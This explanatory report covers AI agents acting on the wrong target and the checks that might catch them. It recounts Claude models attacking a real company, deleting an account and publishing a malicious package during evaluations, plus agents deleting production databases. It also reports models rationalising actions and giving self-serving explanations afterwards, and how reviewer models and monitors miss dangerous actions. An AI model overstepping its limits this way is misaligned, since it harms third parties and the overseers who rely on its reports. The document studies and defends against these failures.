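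The publisher is also worth checking. In Raj and Sahu's detector, the number of maintainers and the presence of a GitHub link provided 82% of the signal, but an attacker can supply both. Following the link to the package from the project's own website is safer, though websites can be wrong too. In August 2026 researchers found references to unclaimed names on 120 domains, in files that companies publish for AI agents to read, according to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*. The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026) reports that by registering one such name, the researchers got a large company's agent to contact their server. Those agents took the names from documentation rather than inventing them.

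An approved list stops both new inventions and old, unrelated packages, provided that whoever approves a package checks what it does. Spracklen and colleagues call such lists blunt because someone has to keep updating them. But keeping a list updated for agents may be manageable. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that only 1.3% of agents' proposed code changes added a new library, so having a person approve each new library would seldom interrupt the agents. That figure excludes packages that an agent installs while working but doesn't add to the project.

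Many projects also have a lockfile, which records the exact version of every package in use, and often a checksum of its contents, so that later installations fetch the same files. It doesn't show whether the first choice was right. An agent that can add packages will usually update the lockfile at the same time, so an invented package would be recorded there like any other. A lockfile protects against newly invented packages only if the agent can install only the packages listed in it and needs approval to change it.

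## Incidents in which an agent acted on the wrong target

An agent that installs `tabula` to read tables from a PDF gets a real package that does a different job. In 2026, agents also acted on the wrong company or the wrong database, with worse results. These incidents are harder to interpret than experiments because there is usually no comparison case in which only the name differs. In three of them, the agent seems to have mistaken one target for another, but only one clearly involved a matching name.

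### A fictional company and its real namesake

That case comes from *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published on 30 July 2026. Anthropic uses capture-the-flag exercises to measure how well its models can attack computer systems. The model reads a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to find hidden information, called the flag. In one exercise, built by the outside firm Irregular, the flag was the name of a user of a made-up company's chat application. The made-up company had almost the same name as a real one with a live website.

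In the run that Anthropic later studied most closely, Claude Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without finding the flag. It then searched for anything else belonging to the fictional company and found the real one. It broke into the real company's systems, downloaded user records and deleted a user's account. Three other runs of the exercise went much the same way and reached the same company.

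The shared name alone could not have caused this. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. The prompt also did not limit where the model could look for the flag. The instructions therefore gave the model some reason to treat anything it could reach as part of the exercise.

That reason became much weaker once the model saw a working business with real users. In all four runs, Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it didn't stop in any of them. In two of the runs, it argued that the real company must be part of the exercise.

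Anthropic first judged the July incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a fault in the models' values. The harness is the software that runs the tests. Anthropic argued that the models had believed they were in a simulation, and that this belief was arguably reasonable. Even at the time, this argument fit Opus 4.7 poorly, because the model had recognised that the company was real.

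### Anthropic's revised account

In September 2026, Anthropic published a longer assessment, which also covered a fourth incident that its first search had missed. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they had said. It now named two faults, biased reasoning (interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action) and recklessness (a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm).

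The clearest evidence of biased reasoning concerns a different model, Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package under an unclaimed name while insisting that the internet was simulated. Anthropic showed the outputs from the incident one at a time to separate copies of Mythos 5, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised evidence that the systems were real in only about 1% of its actions.

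Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It identified the company as real but treated an attack on it as permitted, and Anthropic faults the model for not checking that it was. To find out what the behaviour depended on, Anthropic replayed parts of the transcript with one piece of evidence added. The table shows how often the model then acted on the real company's system.

| Added evidence | Only read pages or data | Went further | Total |
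|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | 68.7% |
| Registration record of a business several years old | 50.0% | 16.7% | 66.7% |
| Notice on the company's system that access is not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | 22.9% |
| Note from the operator that access is prohibited | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Evidence that the model lacked permission made a large difference, while more evidence that the company was real made almost none. The percentages are consistent with 48 replays per version, and if that is the number, the effect of the notice is very unlikely to be due to chance. The replays all build on a transcript in which the model had already found the company, so they don't show what it would have done if given the same warning at the start.

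The experiment suggests that Opus 4.7 acted because it treated the company as part of the exercise. In its reasoning, it repeatedly justified this on the grounds that the exercise network could reach the site and that the site had the same name as the target.

### What the shared name contributed

The shared name very probably determined which company the model attacked. Opus 4.7 was looking for things that belonged to the fictional company, and four separate runs arrived at the same real company's site. That would be hard to explain without the shared name.

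It is less clear that the name made the model willing to attack a real company. In two of the other incidents, models attacked outside systems with no reported match between names. In one, an internal research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model then mistook neighbouring systems on the network for other competitors' exercises and broke into one. In the other, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so didn't work. It then entered a third party's machine.

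Like Opus 4.7, both models were stuck and could reach systems they believed were part of the exercise. When Anthropic replayed the research model's transcript and gave it a way to quit without penalty, it quit every time within four turns of discovering that its target was down. Being unable to finish or leave a task may therefore have contributed more to the attacks than any name did, though Anthropic didn't report the same test for Opus 4.7.

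Other Claude models also responded differently to the shared name. Anthropic replayed the Opus 4.7 transcript up to the discovery of the real company and sampled one further turn from each model. Mythos 5.1 declined to proceed in about 82% of replays, Opus 5 in just under half, and Opus 4.7 itself in about 17%. Because the replays covered only one turn, a model that declined might still have proceeded later in the run.

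None of the replays of the Opus 4.7 incident changed the company's name. Anthropic did change a name in the research model's transcript, at a point where that model had recognised a real company and stopped. In replays of up to ten actions from there, the model stopped 5.5% of the time, but never when Anthropic substituted a fictitious company name or made other identifying details look fake. This tested whether the name looked real, not whether it matched a target's name. The effect is also small compared with that of other changes, such as inserting a neutral sentence into the model's reasoning, which raised the stopping rate to 14%.

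A shared name is normally good evidence that two references are to the same company, and security exercises often include realistic details, so following the name to the website was an understandable first step. But the agent kept relying on the name after finding evidence against the match, and it didn't ask who had given permission. The mistake in the calendar example was similar.

Opus 4.7 explicitly but wrongly inferred from the name that a particular company was its target. It doesn't seem to have chosen an action just because the action's wording resembled the goal. Of these incidents, this one comes closest to a name-driven choice, and a person could make the same mistake.

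Another misleading label may have helped keep the attack going. Inside the real company's system, the model found accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com". Anthropic suspects that other AI agents had left them there. "CTF" is the usual abbreviation for capture the flag, and later in the run the model considered whether the exercise's creator had added a user to the database to serve as the flag. The accounts can't be why the model first attacked the company, because it found them only after getting in.

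Both accounts of the incident come from Anthropic. It released the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident with the September assessment, but not the transcripts of the four Opus 4.7 runs. It has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluation organisation, access to the transcripts for a separate investigation.

### PocketOS and the staging volume

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system where developers test changes before customers see them. Jer Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent found a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do.

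To delete the volume, the agent needed an access token, a code that authorises requests to Railway, the company hosting the data. It found one in a file unrelated to its task and deleted the volume with a single request, which took nine seconds. The volume held PocketOS's production database, the live one its customers relied on.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It added that it had neither checked whether the two environments shared the volume nor read Railway's documentation on the subject.

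Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains and didn't know that it could also delete data. According to Crane, every Railway token has this much power. But Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that this token had access to the whole account, the widest scope available, and that Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment. He concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious.

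A token limited to staging could not have deleted a production volume. But Crane also wanted tokens limited to particular operations, and the only option on Abdelwahab's list that clearly allows this is meant for third-party apps. So the two accounts conflict less than they first seem to.

Railway also carried out the deletion immediately, because the request came directly from software. Users who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to cancel, and Railway has since added the same delay for requests sent by software.

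The accounts of the backups differ partly because Crane wrote about 30 hours after the deletion, before Railway had recovered the data. Railway's ordinary backups had disappeared along with the volume, and PocketOS had restored a three-month-old copy. PocketOS's customers handled arrivals that Saturday without recent booking records, which Crane helped them reconstruct from payments, calendars and emails. Railway also kept separate disaster backups at another site, and Abdelwahab reports that it later recovered all the data.

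The token's permissions and the missing delay explain why one request could do so much damage, but not why the agent thought deleting a volume was a sensible repair. The word "staging" may have influenced the agent if it assumed everything it encountered during a staging task belonged to staging. Little evidence supports this, though. The delete request identified the volume by a string of letters and numbers, and neither Crane nor Abdelwahab mentions a misleading volume name.

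If its own explanation is accurate, the PocketOS agent assumed that staging and production were separate and didn't check. Abdelwahab suggests instead that agents often don't understand the difference between the two. Unnecessary permissions and an unchecked assumption explain the case better than word association does.

### A live database in the "shadow" field

In July 2026, a developer using Claude Opus 5 lost the data behind a personal website. In the original post on Reddit's Anthropic forum, the developer complained that the agent had wiped the entire database within ten minutes. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* dates the event to 28 July and confirms that the developer had given the agent access to the production database.

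Antipov (2026) gives more detail in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, a Russian news report based on the post. The developer was reworking the site's comparison pages and had allowed the agent to run commands and fix problems with the database's structure and contents. The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages changes to a database's structure, and ran `prisma migrate diff`.

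This command can use a shadow database, a disposable database where Prisma replays the project's saved changes to determine the intended structure. The agent entered the live database's address as the shadow database's address, so Prisma emptied the live database and started rebuilding it from an outdated set of changes.

All 22 tables lost their contents, including users, reviews and almost 130 records about software tools. Two tables disappeared completely because the outdated files didn't mention them. The agent then told the developer that it had destroyed the database and was at fault. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

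The details don't establish the claim in Antipov's headline that Claude confused the production database with a test one. Prisma treated the live database as disposable because the agent had put that database's address in the shadow field. The agent may have thought the address belonged to a test database, it may have known the database was live but not realised that Prisma would empty it, or it may have had no other address to use. Antipov quotes the agent only after the damage, so any of these remains possible.

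No one reports a test database with a similar name. If a word misled the agent, it was more likely `diff`, which in programming usually means a comparison that changes nothing. An agent that judged the command by its name could have thought it harmless. This is only a guess, and an agent that didn't know how shadow databases work would have made the same mistake whatever the command was called.

Prisma's design explains the damage much better. Madden (2026), writing for Prisma, explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that the tool empties the shadow database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. The tool usually creates this database itself, but many hosting services don't allow that, and there the user has to supply an address. The documentation warns against entering the live database's address, but a user who overlooks the warning can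 erase real data.

Madden calls such losses failures of tools rather than agents. Prisma had a commercial reason to say so, since the article promotes a new version that doesn't use a shadow database. But the old version would also have erased the data if a person had entered the address. The missing check and the agent's access to the live database are enough to explain the loss, though the agent should still have checked what the command would do before running it.

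Madden describes another case in which an agent dropped 87 tables when asked to change a single field. The project's settings file pointed to the production database, and the software didn't check which database it was about to change. Here too, a wrong address is enough to explain the error without any confusion over names.

### Anthropic's October disclosures

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four categories of behaviour, in which Claude exploited a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data, and evaded limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic rates these cases as much less severe than the earlier incidents. None of the categories is a confusion between similar names, but Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations and some details, so an outsider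 can't rule out that a name contributed to one of the cases.

The form category shows that an agent can act where it shouldn't without confusing two names. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description. The report does not suggest that the model confused the department with another organisation.

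### What an agent's explanation is worth

When an agent explains an earlier action, the model writes new text in response to a question. The explanation may be correct, but it isn't a record of what caused the choice. This applies to the PocketOS agent's reply, which Crane presents as a written confession.

Anthropic's interviews with Opus 4.7 show how much a model's answers can depend on the question. Anthropic paused the transcript at various points during the attack and asked the model whether it was authorised to access the system. It said yes 75% of the time and was otherwise unsure. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the authorisation did not cover such a system.

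The second answer is correct about the permission, but it doesn't show that Opus 4.7 knew this when it attacked. The follow-up question raised an issue the model had almost never considered. In replays of key moments, the model questioned the system's ownership or its own permission in its reasoning only 1.5% of the time.

Pressing a model doesn't always produce a more accurate answer. In one exchange, Mythos 5 estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When Anthropic asked why it was proceeding anyway, the model lowered its estimate to 1 to 2% or less, although the target was real. Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when told that its answer would stay private (27% of the time, compared with 13% otherwise).

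A model's statement about what it would do can be just as unreliable. Anthropic asked the research model whether it would take its next step if it knew for certain that the target was real. It said no in 225 of 300 responses, but in 210 of those it still carried on with the task, usually after arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it planned to do.

Some parts of the PocketOS agent's explanation are easier to verify than others. Crane could check the log to see whether anyone had requested a deletion and whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation. The log isn't enough to confirm that the agent "guessed" that only staging would be affected, because that is a claim about how it reached its decision. A model given the information that a production database disappeared during a staging task could produce this explanation just because it is plausible.

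The evidence from Opus 4.7 is better because the shared name appeared in the model's reasoning during the task, before anyone asked for an explanation. But written reasoning doesn't include everything that influences a model, so the name may have mattered more or less than the reasoning suggests.

Anthropic could test this by recreating the exercise in a closed network with two versions of the outside company, one with the target's name and one with an unrelated name. The model originally found the company by searching for its target's name, so both versions would have to be equally easy to find, for example through a link on a page the model was sure to read. If Opus 4.7 attacked both companies equally often, access alone would be enough to explain the attacks. If it mainly attacked the one with the target's name, the name would have influenced its decision to attack as well as its choice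 of company.

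## Checking a planned action from outside the model

An agent's explanation of a mistake comes only after the damage, so developers also need to check actions before they run. The software around an agent can hold each tool call and test it, then run it, return it to the agent with an objection, or ask a person to decide. The checks below don't require access to the model's internal activity or rely on its stated reasons.

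### Renaming the tools and asking again

Researchers use the renaming test to study models, but software could also apply it to a single decision:

1. Hold the proposed call and keep a copy of the conversation so far.
2. Replace each tool's name with a neutral label wherever it appears, leaving the descriptions, arguments and order unchanged.
3. Ask the agent for the call again.
4. Translate the label back and compare the two choices.

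One of Qi and colleagues' test requests asks for the conversion rate from euros to dollars on 1 January 2022. The agent has three tools, whose names all begin with `currency_conversion`:

| Label | Rest of the original name | What the description says |
|---|---|---|
| `tool_1` | `convert` | Converts an amount of money at the latest rate |
| `tool_2` | `get_latest_rate` | Gets the latest rate |
| `tool_3` | `get_rate` | Gets the rate on a specified date |

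Suppose the agent first calls `convert`, which resembles the word "conversion" in the request, and then picks `tool_3` when numbered labels replace the tool names. `tool_3` is correct because it is the only tool that accepts a date. But the software can detect only that the choices differ, so it should return both candidates to the agent with their documentation, or ask the user, rather than accept the second choice automatically.

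A changed choice may only mean that renaming removed useful information. If the description of `get_latest_rate` were just "Gets a rate", the word "latest" would be the only sign that the tool ignores dates. After the renaming, an agent that had correctly chosen `get_rate` might switch to `tool_2`, and the software would flag a correct call.

Complete descriptions don't prevent false alarms either. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, renaming the right tool raised GPT-6.1 Sol's error rate from 3.9% to 19.6%, so the model must have switched from right to wrong on at least 15.7% of requests. In 1,000 requests, a check that flagged every difference would have raised at least 157 false alarms and at most 39 true ones. The software could reduce the false alarms by discarding calls to the old name and asking the model again. They might also be rarer with neutral labels or a model that reasons first.

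Some choices will differ between runs by chance. If an agent picks one of two tools 90% of the time regardless of their names, two runs will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Comparing the majority choice in five runs with each set of names lowers this to about 2%, but it takes ten model calls instead of one.

As in the calendar example, an unchanged choice doesn't prove that the agent was right. The descriptions still contain words from the request, and those words can also steer the choice by association.

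Software engineers call the general method metamorphic testing. They change an input in a way that shouldn't affect the output, then check that the output stays the same. This is useful when nobody knows the right answer. *LLMORPH* (2026), which automates such tests for language tasks, doesn't need labelled data. *LGMT* (2026) rewrites logic problems in 20 ways that preserve the answer and reports each disagreement as a defect.

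In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 19 science problems in eight versions, one of them unchanged to measure random variation. The most stable model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, kept nearly the same score in 79.6% of cases. Hermes-4-70B did so in only 50.7%, but its solutions were closer to the reference solutions, scoring 0.667 compared with Qwen3's 0.514. A more stable model can therefore still be a worse one, although these scores measure how similar two texts are in meaning and don't show how many final answers were right.

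These three projects test written answers, not tool calls. For agents, renaming is probably more useful before deployment than as a check on every action. A developer could apply renaming to many requests to find the tools that agents recognise only by name, then improve those tools' descriptions.

### Simulating the plan

A plan validator such as VAL simulates a PDDL plan without using the language model, and the actions' names don't affect its verdict. In the earlier problem with three blocks, b is on c and the goal is to have c on a. An agent that followed the wording of the goal might propose picking up c and stacking it on a. VAL would reject the first step because c isn't clear. It would also reject a plan that only moved b to the table, which can be executed but doesn't achieve the goal.

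*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) presents a method that uses such programs. A language model proposes a plan, and external critics, including validators, check it. If a critic rejects the plan, the system sends the objection back to the model, which tries again. The loop ends when every critic accepts a plan or the system reaches a set limit. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) recommends this over asking the model to criticise its own plan, because an external verifier can certify that the final plan is correct.

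LLM-Modulo is still useful now that newer models can plan, because even a strong model makes some mistakes that a validator would catch. The validator's guarantee covers only the plans it accepts, and doesn't ensure that the model will ever propose a valid one.

The October 2026 study *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* gives some idea of how many errors a validator could stop. It tested four models on 50 tasks in five domains, such as stacking blocks, assigning traffic to servers and finding beds for hospital patients. The models were given the rules in English, while VAL checked their actions against a hidden PDDL version. They either wrote a complete plan or acted step by step, with tools for looking up the current state. In the step-by-step version, an action whose preconditions didn't hold ended the run.

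GPT-4o had the best result, solving 77.5% of the solvable tasks when it wrote a complete plan, but it solved only 40% when it acted step by step. Impossible actions caused 89% of the failed plans and 84% of the failed step-by-step runs.

A validator between the agent and the world would have stopped all these impossible actions. The study recommends one but didn't test it, so it doesn't show whether agents would recover after a rejection. Ten of the tasks had no solution, and the models identified these as unsolvable in only 32 of 360 attempts. An agent that misses this could keep proposing plans until it reached the limit.

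The four models are old and don't reason at length before answering. The action names also kept their ordinary meanings throughout, so the study can't show how many of the errors came from word association, though the cause makes no difference to a validator.

Validating the whole plan before the first action is safer than checking each step as it comes. Goebel and Zips (2025), in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, found that o1 could carry out 73.4% of the steps it planned, the best result among the nine models tested, all of which are now old. An agent that checked only the next step could complete most of a bad plan before getting stuck, perhaps after doing something it couldn't reverse.

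### When the formal model is missing or wrong

Few everyday tools come with a formal description, so someone has to write one. A language model can help, and the original LLM-Modulo proposal includes this among its roles. But if the model writes the description from the tool's name, it may build the same mistaken association into the validator. For the calendar tool `cancel_meeting`, it might write:

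```
(:action cancel_meeting
  :parameters (?m)
  :precondition (scheduled ?m)
  :effect (and (not (scheduled ?m)) (attendees-notified ?m)))
```

Both effects are wrong for the other attendees, but a validator using this description would approve the call because it seems to achieve both parts of the goal. The developer should write the effects from the documentation and then confirm them by running the tool on a test calendar.

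A formal model can also be accurate but leave out details that matter. In *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, Daneshi, Patra and colleagues demonstrate a travel system in which a conventional planner decides what to book and a language-model agent makes each booking. The planner doesn't know every price and time, so an agent can make a successful booking that conflicts with the rest of the trip. Another module therefore compares each result with the plan. If it finds a conflict, the system updates its record of the facts and makes a new plan. The check happens after the booking, so it works best for bookings the agent can cancel.

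Software doesn't need a model of the goal to check whether a command can run. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested a checker that examines a command's syntax, whether the program it calls exists, and whether that program accepts the given options. On 9,930 commands, the checker caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10% of the valid ones. It typically took about 2.5 milliseconds per command.

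The syntax and existence checks caught half of the errors without any false alarms. All the false alarms came from looking up options in the help text, where the program failed to find some valid ones. Ignoring one ambiguous kind of option lowered the false-alarm rate to 7% without causing the program to miss more errors, though none of the test errors involved that kind of option.

Althoubi made the invalid commands by breaking valid ones, so the catch rate may not apply to agents' own mistakes. The program also doesn't check whether a command does what the user wanted, so it would accept a valid command that does the wrong job, just as a registry check accepts an unrelated package.

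### Finding out what a name refers to

An agent can choose the right tool and still use it on the wrong thing. Suppose Alex asks an agent to cancel "my training job", and the computing cluster lists two jobs:

| Job name | Identifier | Owner | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| `training-job` | 8841 | Priya | production |
| `exp-0412` | 8907 | Alex | test |

An agent that chooses a job by its name would cancel Priya's job. To prevent this, the software can look up the job's identifier, owner and environment before running the call and compare them with the request. If several jobs match, it should ask the user which one they mean. It should then pass on the identifier instead of the name, so that the call can't affect a different job.

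Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a real case like this in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs on a cluster, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it without establishing that it belonged to the user. Anthropic doesn't report whether it was the wrong job.

Duplicate names cause errors even when the agent's intention is clear. Althoubi tested 640 edits to Python files. When an edit identified the function to replace only by name, it changed a different function with the same name 12.7% of the time and raised no error. Edits that quoted the surrounding code never changed the wrong code, as long as the software required a close match and rejected ambiguous ones. These edits failed more often when the file had changed, but the agent could see the failure and try again.

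A dry run shows what a command would do without carrying it out. For the training job, it might list the job's owner and the hours of work that would be lost by cancelling it. Some tools don't have a dry run, and where one exists, a developer must confirm that it changes nothing.

Looking up facts helps only if there is a rule to compare them with. For example, knowing that a file belongs to someone else doesn't rule out deleting it unless the request covers only the user's own files. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The agents proposed 143 actions outside the limits in the benchmark's answer key. For 132 of these, neither the user's request nor anything the tools had returned stated the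 limit.

The researchers then had nine models judge a fixed set of the recorded actions. The table shows how often the models approved an out-of-scope action (a miss) or blocked a permitted one.

| Information given to the models | Misses | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Request and tool calls | 58% | 25% |
| Also tool outputs, owner and status | 59% | 16% |
| Request and tool calls, with the limits stated | 9% | 9% |

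Adding the tool outputs, owner and status to the version with stated limits reduced misses to 1%. Those limits came from the answer key, so these figures show what is possible when a user states the limits completely. Most users won't, but software can apply a default rule, such as allowing changes only to the user's own objects, and require an explicit exception for anything else.

Stating the limits also helped the agents themselves. When they repeated the tasks with the limits in the request, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Without stated limits, they almost never proposed such actions when the request named its exact targets, but did so in 31 to 75% of requests with the vaguest descriptions.

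### Asking a person

Developers often require a person's approval for actions that an agent can't undo. The reviewer may know things that the software doesn't, but approval works only if the reviewer reads the request carefully.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions where one approval request contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Auto mode, in which a second model decides, blocked 89% of the same commands.

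Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison. The testers also worked in a test environment where they had little to lose, so people responsible for a real database might be more careful. Still, the decline during a session suggests that frequent requests wear down attention. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run individual actions but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Some of that difference must be because most individual actions are harmless.

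These results favour asking for confirmation rarely and showing the facts that matter. "Cancel job 8841, owned by Priya, in production?" gives Alex a reason to stop that "Cancel training-job?" doesn't. In the PocketOS case, a request naming the production database might have prevented the deletion.

### Review by a second model

A second model can check requirements that no formal rule covers, such as whether an action fits the request. It reads the request and the proposed action, then either allows the action or returns it with an objection.

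The reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't influence the reviewer, and removes tool outputs because they may contain malicious instructions. A quick first stage flags actions that need a closer look, and a second stage reasons about those before deciding whether to allow them.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
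|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The first column covers 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff. The second covers only 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, so the true miss rate for the full system could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had permitted the action. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The reviewer accepted an action that loosely fitted the words of the request, which is close to the mistake it was supposed to catch. Anthropic's account doesn't establish that word association was the cause.

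Yang, Zhou and colleagues found much higher error rates. The reviewers in the three coding agents missed 54 to 93% of out-of-scope actions and blocked 10 to 37% of permitted ones. The difference from Anthropic's figures comes partly from the tests. Most of the out-of-scope actions broke limits that the reviewers had no way of knowing. When the researchers submitted the same actions again with the limits stated, all three reviewers improved:

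| Agent | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The Claude Code figures are especially uncertain, since its reviewer missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions on three occasions.

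Using a stronger reviewer from the same company didn't help Codex or Qwen Code. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage and the software treats a refusal as a block. With the stronger reviewer, Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 permitted actions in another test, up from 23.

A reviewer may share the agent's word associations. In the October 2026 study, one version of the agent had the same model review each proposed action, using the same history and no tools. Impossible actions ended 66% of runs on solvable tasks, compared with 67% without the reviewer. The share of runs that used up all their turns rose from 0.6% to 15%, and the agent used 1.8 times as many tokens.

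A reviewer that runs on a different model may still share the agent's associations. Most of the models in *BiasBusters* tended to favour the same services, and five recent models had 104 invented package names in common. If the agent and the reviewer have both learned that `cancel_meeting` cancels a meeting for everyone, the reviewer will approve the call.

*Reinforced Agent* (Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh, 2026) compared two reviewers of GPT-4o's tool calls. When GPT-4o reviewed its own calls, it corrected 34.9% of the wrong ones and made 12.9% of the right ones wrong. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the reviewer, the figures were 36.8% and 11.7%. The difference is small, and o3-mini also reasons before answering, so this is little evidence that a different model's word associations helped.

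These rates can't both apply to the whole test. Without a reviewer, GPT-4o was right about 91% of the time, so about 90 of every 1,000 calls would be wrong. Correcting 36.8% of those would fix 33 calls, but changing 11.7% of the other 910 from right to wrong would add 106 errors. Accuracy would fall to about 84%, but Ta and colleagues report 91.8% with o3-mini as the reviewer. At least one of the rates probably covers a narrower set of cases.

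In a second test, with longer customer-service tasks, having GPT-4o review itself raised the average success rate from 48.7% to 55.8%. Wrong tool choices made up 19% of failures without review and 22% with it. If both figures describe this comparison, wrong tool choices caused about 10% of all tasks to fail either way. Review reduced failures from broken policy rules but not from wrong tool choices, the kind of error that word association would cause. This could be because the reviewer shares the planner's associations, but it may also just have been better at spotting broken rules.

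One possible remedy is to give the reviewer only the request, the tool's documentation and the facts about the target, without the tool names. None of these studies tested this. As with renaming, incomplete documentation could lead the reviewer to flag a good call. A wrong description of what is allowed would also produce wrong verdicts, as it did for the judge in the car wash tests.

### How many alarms would be false?

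A check that catches most wrong actions can still raise mostly false alarms if wrong actions are rare. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 2% of them wrong, and a check catches 80% of the wrong ones but also flags 5% of the right ones. The check would flag 16 wrong actions and 49 right ones.

| | Wrong actions | Right actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check raises an alarm | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Check raises no alarm | 4 | 931 | 935 |
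| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

If p is the share of actions that are wrong, c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are true = pc / [pc + (1 − p)f].

Here 16 of the 65 alarms are correct, or about 25%, which means about three false alarms for each correct one. The check is still worthwhile if a wrong action would do more than about three times as much harm as a false alarm, ignoring the resources needed to run the check. Wrongly deleting a database easily meets that standard, but giving a temporary file a bad name doesn't.

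The developer could check only the risky actions. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 actions are hard to undo, and these include 10 of the 20 wrong ones. The check would raise 8 true alarms and 4 or 5 false ones, so about 64% of its alarms would be true. But 12 wrong actions would go through instead of 4, because 10 of them would not be checked. This is worthwhile only if those 10 are easy to undo.

If errors were no more common among the risky actions, only 2 of the 100 would be wrong, and about 25% of the alarms would still be true. But there would be far fewer alarms, and each would concern something important.

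Lowering the false-alarm rate also helps. At Anthropic's measured rates, the original 1,000 actions would produce about 17 true alarms and 4 false ones. But if only one action in 1,000 were wrong, there would still be about 4 false alarms and at most one true alarm.

False alarms also add up over a long task. If each correct action has a 5% chance of triggering a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 correct actions is 92%. If the chance per action is 0.4%, the chance of at least one is 18%. Claude Code therefore returns a blocked action to the agent, which can try something else, and asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

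It makes sense to run fast, reliable checks on every action, such as whether a command's syntax is valid and its target exists. Slower or less accurate checks, such as review by a second model, are better reserved for actions that could do serious damage, with a person approving the few that nobody can undo. Claude Code partly follows this pattern by letting the agent read files and edit those inside the project without review.

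The developer has to judge an action's risk by what it does, not by its name. A list based on names would probably misclassify `prisma migrate diff` as harmless.

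## Reading the agent's reasoning and internal activity before it acts

Many agents write out their reasoning before they make a tool call, and whoever runs the model can also record the numbers it computes. Both exist before the call runs, so either might show that the agent is about to choose a tool because of its name. The written reasoning is easier to read, but it helps only if it mentions what influenced the choice.

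### How often models mention what changed their answer

Researchers usually test this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the answer changes. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints that all pointed to the same wrong answer. Whenever a model switched to that answer, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the written reasoning openly relied on the hint. The reasoning did so in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

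| Hint | Answers changed | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A metadata tag contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from a restricted database | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The metadata tag is the hint most like a tool's name or the tag `[WEB_INDEX_742]`, although it contains an explicit answer. The reasoning still did not acknowledge it in about 30% of cases.

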